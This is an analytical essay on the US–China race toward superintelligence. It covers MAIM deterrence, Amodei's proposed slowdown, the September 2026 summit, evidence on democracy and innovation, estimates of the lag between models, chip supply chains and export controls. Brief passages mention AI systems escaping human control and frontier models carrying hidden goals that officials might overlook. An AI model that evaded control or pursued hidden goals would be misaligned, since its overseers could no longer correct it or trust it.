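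"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that the great powers deter one another through a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would make clear that it would disable any rival project that looked like a bid for superintelligence. It might begin with covert sabotage of a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. If every state expected its own attempt to fail, none would make one. To keep the system stable, states would agree in advance on how they might escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and share enough information for others to distinguish ordinary AI services from a dangerous project.

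Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whatever governments prefer, and governments can only control how well they manage it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but couldn't stop AI development permanently. As algorithms and chips improved, a state might eventually not need a large data center that others could attack. Deterrence could also become more dangerous as defenses improved. If AI made a project almost impossible to hack, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. Deterrence also works only if every government believes the threats, and one that didn't might continue its project and start a war by accident.

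Attackers would also need to know when to act. Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He wants them to name a specific gap in capability, such as cyberattacks that American systems couldn't detect or recover from, and to say whether it would last beyond the next model. He was criticizing Amodei's September essay, but the complaint applies just as well to MAIM, because a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project that goes too far unless its rivals know what would trigger the sabotage.

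Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This is partly unfair, because Amodei mentions that Chinese projects could lose control of their systems. But if AI is as hard to control as Amodei fears, China is less likely to be able to use it to dominate democracies, and democracies are also less likely to be able to use it to defend themselves.

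### If only one side holds back

Few critics of racing want the United States simply to stop. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that it can't stop while China continues. In the payoff table, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Amodei tries to avoid that result with his rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead.

A joint agreement would avoid it too, if each side could tell whether the other was cheating. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that penalties would have to be very strong, and that few people have worked out what they could be. Severe economic sanctions are one possibility. Rendall and his co-authors are unsure whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Inspection would therefore be easier now, while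 frontier AI needs enormous data centers, than later. That is a good reason to negotiate soon, but it also means that any agreement might eventually stop working.

Some cooperation needs much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. For the same reason, a country that found a reliable way to control AI could gain by sharing it with its rivals. The main drawback is that an AI that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to an army.

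### Beijing's answer and the September summit

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, 2026. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and said all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

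China's commerce ministry was harsher. It called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony," according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated one executive's essay almost as though it were American policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, explained why people might see it that way, saying that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security.

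Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. China wants the chips Amodei would deny it, so its officials and state media have an interest in making this complaint. It is still a problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes a stronger position will help democracies persuade China to slow down, but Chinese leaders may see no reason to slow down for a country that is trying to get further ahead of them.

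The two countries still held talks despite the angry words. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," though Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence."

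*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs. Xi said AI must develop under human control, but the terms Xinhua announced don't limit what either country may build or provide for inspections, so they do little to slow a race.

The channel could still make war less likely. If a swarm of AI agents attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing could ask whether Washington had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They planned the next round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. For now, there is little evidence of progress beyond what the two leaders agreed in September.

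## Whether democracies innovate more

Drexler thought democracies could stay ahead partly because they had led in most of science and technology for decades. That record is a good guide to the future only if political freedom helped produce it. If democracies led mainly because they were rich, an autocracy that became rich could catch up.

### Criticism and openness

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reason to expect freedom to help innovation. He thought people learn by guessing and then discovering which guesses are wrong. Scientists are poor judges of their own guesses, so science depends on rivals who try to refute them. idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) quotes him attributing scientific objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to any one scientist's effort to be objective. Popper thought politics needed the same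 process. A new policy is also a guess, and a government finds out sooner that the policy has failed if people can complain about it and vote for someone else.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz applied this idea to military technology. Peterson writes in *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor* that he also influenced Drexler, who based a proposal in *Engines of Creation* on Kantrowitz's idea of a "Science Court" where experts would cross-examine each other in public.

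In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argues that a democracy gains more from keeping fewer secrets than its enemies do, even though they can read whatever it publishes. A new idea usually has to win support outside an organization before the people in charge will listen, and that is much harder if the project is secret. Powerful people also hold on to some mistakes because their money or reputation depends on them. Critics can attack such a mistake in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political fight, which the stronger side wins whether or not it is right. Kantrowitz expects openness to matter most for large advances, because small ones need planning more than discovery.

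His best example is cryptography. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, objected to research that a handful of mathematicians were publishing openly. The agency feared that other countries would learn from this research that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz points out that the NSA must have expected those countries' secret agencies to miss what a few open researchers would find. If those agencies could miss such findings, the NSA could too.

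Kantrowitz credits the physicist Niels Bohr with saying that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness." Kantrowitz mainly wanted to show that openness helps a country compete in an arms race, whereas Bohr wanted openness mainly because he hoped it would prevent one. Near the end of the Second World War, Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss the atomic bomb with other powers, and his 1950 *Open Letter to the United Nations* argued that only full openness on all sides could create trust between nations.

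The evidence in the essay is thin. Kantrowitz notes that technology advanced fastest during the Industrial Revolution, in the open societies of western Europe and America. But Britain was hardly a democracy when its Industrial Revolution began, since only a small minority of adults could vote. In Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz admitted that he still needed to study the history of secrecy.

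*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a review of Kantrowitz's essay, objects that private companies in open societies usually develop their products in secret, yet don't fail in the way he says secret government projects do. A reader of the review adds that the NSA probably discovered an important codebreaking method years before outside researchers did, and sees no clear sign that agencies get steadily worse after decades of secrecy.

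An autocracy might also get much of the benefit of openness by letting engineers criticize each other's work while forbidding criticism of its rulers. China's many open-weight models show that an autocracy can allow this kind of openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expects openness to do mostly good in the short term but finds its longer-term effects complicated, partly because sharing research can narrow the gaps between competitors.

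### Comparing countries

Democracies innovate more than autocracies on average. Democracy may not be the reason, because rich countries are both more likely to be democratic and better able to pay for research. In the hypothetical example below, every rich country produces 100 inventions a year and every poor country produces 10, whatever its type of government.

| | Rich countries | Poor countries | Average inventions per country |
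|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 40 | 10 | 82 |
| Autocracies | 10 | 40 | 28 |

The average democracy invents almost three times as much as the average autocracy, but democracy makes no difference among rich countries or among poor ones.

To avoid this mistake, researchers can follow the same countries over time and see whether innovation rises after a country becomes democratic. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) did this for 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They compared the change in countries that became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that didn't, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries and of worldwide trends. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were. These results don't support Popper's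 hypothesis that democracy promotes innovation.

In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues tested the same hypothesis on 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, measuring innovation by patent and trademark applications. They used earlier values of the data to help separate cause from effect, and found that democracy promotes innovation. However, this method can give different answers depending on which earlier values researchers include, and a new trademark may represent only a new brand.

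Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, try to explain the conflicting results by suggesting that democracy affects innovation indirectly. They test whether it does so through institutions that help markets work or through better information processing. They find that most of the effect comes through information, which is close to what Popper expected. Indirect effects are hard to establish, though, because something else, such as education, could improve both a country's use of information and its innovation. And if von Knebel is right that AI will help autocrats process information, democracies' advantage may shrink.

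The evidence that democracy helps economies grow is stronger. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, studied about 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic crisis, so the growth that follows could be an ordinary recovery. The study therefore adjusted for the path of each country's GDP before the transition, as well as for the country's lasting characteristics. It found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent in the long run, the figure von Knebel cites. Spread over 25 years, that would be about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

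A country can grow by improving its schools or by adopting other countries' technology, so growth is only a rough guide to innovation. But the result suggests how democracy could help innovation indirectly, even if Gao and colleagues are right that it has no direct effect. If democracy makes countries richer, and richer countries can pay for more research, a study that adjusts for income will miss part of the benefit.

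These studies provide little evidence about the United States and China in particular. Their estimates come mainly from countries that changed their type of government, such as South Korea and Spain, and most of those countries were importing more technology than they invented. China was an autocracy throughout the years studied and the United States was a democracy, so neither can be compared before and after such a change. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could produce more inventions in total while producing fewer per person.

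### When repression pays for innovation

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) study only facial recognition in China, which lets them trace causes more closely. They ask whether the technology helps the government suppress unrest, and whether the government's purchases for that purpose lead companies to innovate.

The researchers combined three kinds of records. News reports covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. A finance ministry database listed almost three million government contracts, including about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The third source was software registrations, which the government required from 7,837 facial-recognition companies when they developed new software.

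Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. They measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much a quantity typically varies. When unrest in a prefecture, a subdivision of a province, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

A growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so this alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. The researchers therefore used weather, such as thunderstorms, which can affect whether people gather in the street but gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy software. When they looked only at the unrest that weather helped to predict, the effect was larger, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

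They then tested whether the technology reduces unrest. Some kinds of weather usually bring more unrest, but this effect was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half as large where they had bought cameras as well. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that surveillance, rather than better-run local government, reduced the unrest. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of four versions it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

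The last step was to measure how the contracts affected the companies. Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Before they got the contracts, the winners had not been increasing their software output faster than other companies. They also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similarly troubled places. This is a large difference because very few of these companies export.

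The likely reason is that a company that works for the police can train its algorithms on huge amounts of street video, then use what it has learned to build products for shops. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can reinforce each other. Unrest leads the government to buy AI, which makes further unrest less likely, and the purchases help companies build better AI for the government to buy. They call this an "AI-tocracy" if the cycle is strong enough to outweigh whatever discourages innovators under autocracy, such as the fear that the state will seize their companies.

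The study is good evidence that an autocracy can stimulate innovation in a technology its rulers want, but much weaker evidence that autocracy helps AI in general. Most of the new products were small advances, and the researchers could not test whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also do not think China's success in AI comes mainly from repression, and they point out that democracies pay for innovation that strengthens the state too. For example, the Pentagon's DARPA funded the work that led to the internet.

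### Selling surveillance abroad

If police contracts make Chinese companies better at surveillance, those companies should do well abroad too. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

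In the same group of economies, the average well-established democracy made 2.4 deals with American sellers and 1.6 with Chinese ones, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 0.8 with American sellers and 2.2 with Chinese ones. Poorer countries buy less technology of any kind, so Beraja and colleagues also compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a well-established democracy, while American exports had no such bias.

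Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more of China's surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who has already decided to crack down has a reason to buy it. In well-established democracies, these imports were not associated with weaker elections.

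The numbers depend partly on what companies choose to announce, and an American company might not announce a deal with a dictator. But the researchers got similar results even without American exports in their comparisons between China and the rest of the world. China's advantage in surveillance therefore seems real, and demand from other autocracies may help maintain it.

### Soviet rockets, genetics and computers

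The Soviet Union succeeded in some sciences and failed badly in others under the same political system. In October 1957 it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, almost four months before the United States did the same with its own. The rocket came from a program to build a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Beraja and colleagues cite Soviet aerospace as another case in which a regime supported a technology because it increased the regime's power.

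Political power did enormous harm to Soviet genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the idea of genes, promised quick improvements in crops and won Stalin's support. The secret police arrested the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison three years later. In 1948 the government made Lysenko's theory official and drove geneticists from their posts. Lysenko kept much of his influence until the mid-1960s, more than a decade after researchers in Britain worked out the structure of DNA.

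This is a clear case of powerful people protecting a mistake they were attached to. That was harder to do in rocketry, where nobody could deny a failed launch, than in farming, where a bad harvest could be blamed on the weather or on saboteurs.

Frontier AI resembles both fields in part. A developer can test within hours whether a new model writes better programs, so an autocracy may notice that a model performs poorly as quickly as a democracy would. Finding out whether a model has hidden goals takes much longer, and officials who want good news could easily dismiss the warning signs. Popper's argument may therefore apply more strongly to AI's safety than to its capabilities, although a company in a democracy can also ignore its critics.

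Soviet computing started well and then fell behind. The country had plenty of talented computer scientists but was poor at getting their inventions into use. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had an electronic computer working by 1951, one of the first in continental Europe. But ministries built machines that couldn't run each other's programs, and factory managers had production targets to meet, so they had little reason to interrupt work to install computers. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 for its main line of computers.

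### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, helps to explain this failure. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, brings most of its benefits when thousands of ordinary businesses learn to use it. Ding rejects the usual view that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that makes it. Businesses can take decades to learn to use a technology, because they have to reorganize their work and hire people who understand it. A country therefore needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

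In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany had the world's best chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to American industries' adoption of machine tools and the training of mechanical engineers. A century later, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese electronics companies were so successful. Ding argues that Japan fell short partly because the United States trained more software engineers and spread computing more widely.

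Ding's argument depends on universities, training and connections between researchers and businesses, which an autocracy can also build, so it doesn't imply that democracies have an automatic advantage. The United States was more democratic than imperial Germany, but Japan was also a democracy when it fell behind. Soviet planning clearly slowed the use of computers, but China today has competing private companies and local officials eager for those companies to adopt AI.

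The theory also rests on a few historical cases in which diffusion was slow. AI might spread faster because a business can use it without building a new factory, and a capable enough system could do much of the reorganizing itself. Diffusion would matter little if superintelligence quickly gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

### Predicting a single breakthrough

Even a strong tendency for democracies to innovate more would give only limited confidence that they would be first to any one invention. Suppose, hypothetically, that democracies are first to make 70 percent of important breakthroughs. Out of 21 equally important and independent breakthroughs, they would have about a 97 percent chance of making most of them first, but a 30 percent chance of losing any particular one. The historical record is therefore less reassuring if a single breakthrough will decide the future than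 if the competition will be long.

Openness might also help least in a project like a race to superintelligence. Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency. His example is the scientific organizations that the United States set up at the start of the Second World War, whose members had not yet begun to abuse secrecy to advance their careers. The Manhattan Project is the obvious success. An autocracy could attempt something similar with scientists trained abroad or in its own more open laboratories, and it might finish before secrecy did much damage.

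The general link between democracy and innovation would matter more if superintelligence came from thousands of small improvements by many competing teams, which is how AI has mostly advanced so far. But those improvements also take compute, money and skilled researchers. A forecaster can measure these directly, and will usually learn more from them than from whether a country holds free elections.

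## Who leads now, and by how much

As of December 2026, the best American AI models are roughly three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. American companies also have far more compute, thanks to chips and tools that come largely from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China leads in electricity, industrial robots, small drones and open-weight models. If a short race to superintelligence decides the future, democracies hold the more important lead, though their lead in models is only a few months and almost entirely American.

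### The gap between models

The simplest way to estimate a gap in months is to take the follower's best model and find when the leader first had one as good. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

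The size of the gap depends on the date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. These figures measure only how long ago an American company was where Moonshot is now. Moonshot might need more or less time than that to reach 368.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The best open models are Chinese, so China's best model should be no further behind than they are. The gap between open and closed models isn't quite the same as the gap between China and the United States, since some Chinese companies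 keep their weights private and some American ones publish theirs.

Epoch has to compare models that took different tests, or benchmarks, many of which became too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that puts AI systems on one scale by estimating how capable each system is and how difficult each benchmark is. Systems that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks, much as students who sat two exams can show which was harder. On this scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

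The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

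Some reports make the race look closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the American lead as 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the source of that figure, warns of growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are. A small difference in scores can also hide a real difference in ability. Two models that score 96 and 98 percent on an exam look almost equal, but the first makes twice as many mistakes.

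The gap has been larger in cyberattack ability. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet Raschka puts the model only 95 days behind in general ability at its release.

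Moonshot has since caught up with where American companies were in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, so the gap on this test was about four months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's data to estimate a longer gap, and treats a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as the best open model.

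| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
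| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

At present, the democracies' lead in AI models is mostly an American lead, and few other democracies compete at this level. *Artificial Intelligence*, the supply-chain study, measures concentration by squaring each country's percentage share of frontier models and adding up the results. Two countries with half each would score 5,000. The score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Epoch counts Google DeepMind's models as both American and British, so Britain has some part in the frontier. France has Mistral, but Epoch scored its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, at about 135, below the 139 it gave the model DeepSeek had released that January.

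### Unreleased models

All these estimates cover models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap also depends on how long each side waits before releasing. As an invented example, suppose the public gap is three months, and the American company used its model privately for five months before release and the Chinese company for two. The true gap would be 3 + 5 − 2 = 6 months. If the Chinese company had waited longer than the American one, the true gap would be shorter than the public one.

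Outsiders have little chance of checking what laboratories keep private. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal work. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders know even less about what Chinese laboratories keep private. American companies probably hold back more, because they have more reason to fear copying, but nobody can say how many months of progress this represents.

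### What a few months are worth

METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. A gap in months can therefore be turned into a ratio of task lengths:

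ratio = 2^(gap in months ÷ 3.6)

A gap of four months is 1.11 doublings in task length, or a factor of about 2.2. If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take about 12.5 hours.

| Gap | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
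| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The last row shows why Anthropic wants a lead of at least a year. At today's pace, the leader's models could do more than three days' work unaided when the follower's could do about a third of a day's.

A follower can also fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones and that closed models could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The calculation assumed that the length of tasks closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.3.

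The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis under different assumptions. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent change in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the ratio for a four-month gap between 2.0 and 2.4. An error that doubled every model's horizon would not affect the ratio.

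The ratio is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the time horizon therefore isn't twice as intelligent, and it may not be twice as useful.

METR's tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's data with those that companies report from their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times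 as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This difference suggests that a lead on METR's tasks is worth less in a real laboratory or army than the table implies. It doesn't show that the gap between American and Chinese models is smaller, because it affects both.

### How much slowing the lead allows

By Amodei's rule, a country with a four-month lead could stop completely for four months before the follower caught up. If it moved at half the follower's speed, the lead would last eight months. In that time, the leader's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 58, instead of the 126 it would have reached at full speed, and the follower would catch up at 58. A leader that wanted to keep a two-month lead could move at half speed for only four months.

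The leader would also need to know how long its lead was. A company that believed it was seven months ahead and paused for six would end up three months behind if its true lead was three. Estimates of the lead differ by more than that, so a cautious government would have to plan around the shortest plausible estimate or find a way to keep checking Chinese progress.

If the leader stopped releasing better models, a follower that depends on copying them might slow down too, and the lead would last longer than this arithmetic implies. The leader could also pause only its releases and continue research, but that would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a system inside the laboratory.

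### Chips and the countries that make them

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers using machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from Japan. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron also make many of the machines that coat, etch and clean the wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data.

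This supply chain is stronger evidence that democracies lead than the models are, because it depends on several democracies that China cannot yet replace. Huawei designs capable AI chips, but Chinese factories must print the finest circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. This is a major reason for the ninefold American advantage in compute that Parrack estimates.

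The chip supply chain is also fragile. China claims Taiwan and could blockade it, and TSMC still does most of its leading-edge work there, although it has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths in October 2025, then agreed to suspend the controls. In return, the United States suspended until November 9, 2026 a rule that extended its own restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China could therefore force the United States to suspend at least one of its restrictions.

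### Money, electricity and researchers

American companies have much more money for AI than Chinese companies do. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio for total investment is probably smaller, because these figures leave out most state funding, which is more important in China. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell more than half of the world's cloud computing.

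China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power plants and transmission lines faster. American developers therefore often wait for power to run chips they already have. Chinese developers have the power but are short of chips, which has so far been the more serious shortage.

The United States and China are closer in research. China produces 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 percent of AI patents, according to The Next Web's account of a Stanford report. Companies can patent minor changes, so the patent figure means less than it seems to. China's 41 percent share of the top papers, which Caixin Global (2026) cites from the same report, is more impressive. But Stanford also counts 50 notable models from American organizations and 30 from Chinese ones.

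American laboratories have long relied on researchers from abroad, including many from China. The Next Web reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. If these researchers keep staying away, the United States will lose an advantage that export controls can't replace.

### How export controls work

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips to control partly by their total processing performance. This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. Anyone sending a controlled chip to a restricted country needs a license. The rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they limit what TSMC can manufacture for Chinese customers.

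American policy has moved in both directions this year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses to sell the H200 to China with case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including that a seller can't export more than half the processing power it ships to American customers. A seller that had shipped the equivalent of a million H200s within the United States could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Military users may not receive any.

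In May the bureau tightened its interpretation of an older rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that a company headquartered in China needs a license for these chips even to use them in another country. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data center. For example, a Malaysian company could buy and own the chips while a Chinese laboratory used them over the internet.

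A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. Data centers that already provide this much have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

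Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one, so a Chinese customer could still evade it by renting a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running copies of a finished one.

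### What the controls have achieved

Chinese companies appear to train their models with less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as many to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, but calls that estimate speculative. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 and GPT-5 scored 150.

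These numbers suggest that a chip shortage has limited how Chinese companies train models but hasn't kept them far from the frontier. The average gap hasn't grown either. It was seven months from 2023 to 2025, and in 2026 even the open models were only about four months behind. If the controls were meant to give democracies a long lead in models, they haven't done so.

The controls may still have worked, because China might have overtaken the United States without them. The United States also changed the rules repeatedly, and Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The November rule will be a better test. If rented chips have been important to Chinese developers and the government enforces the rule, the gap should widen during 2027. If the gap stays at about four months, either the rule is easy to evade or Chinese developers can do without those chips.

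### How a lead leaks

Chinese developers can also stay close by learning from American work. A published method saves a rival from having to find out what works, though the rival still has to train its own model. Even a demonstration can help when the method is secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its method private. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind OpenAI's model.

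Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more direct. The stronger model's owner can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers.

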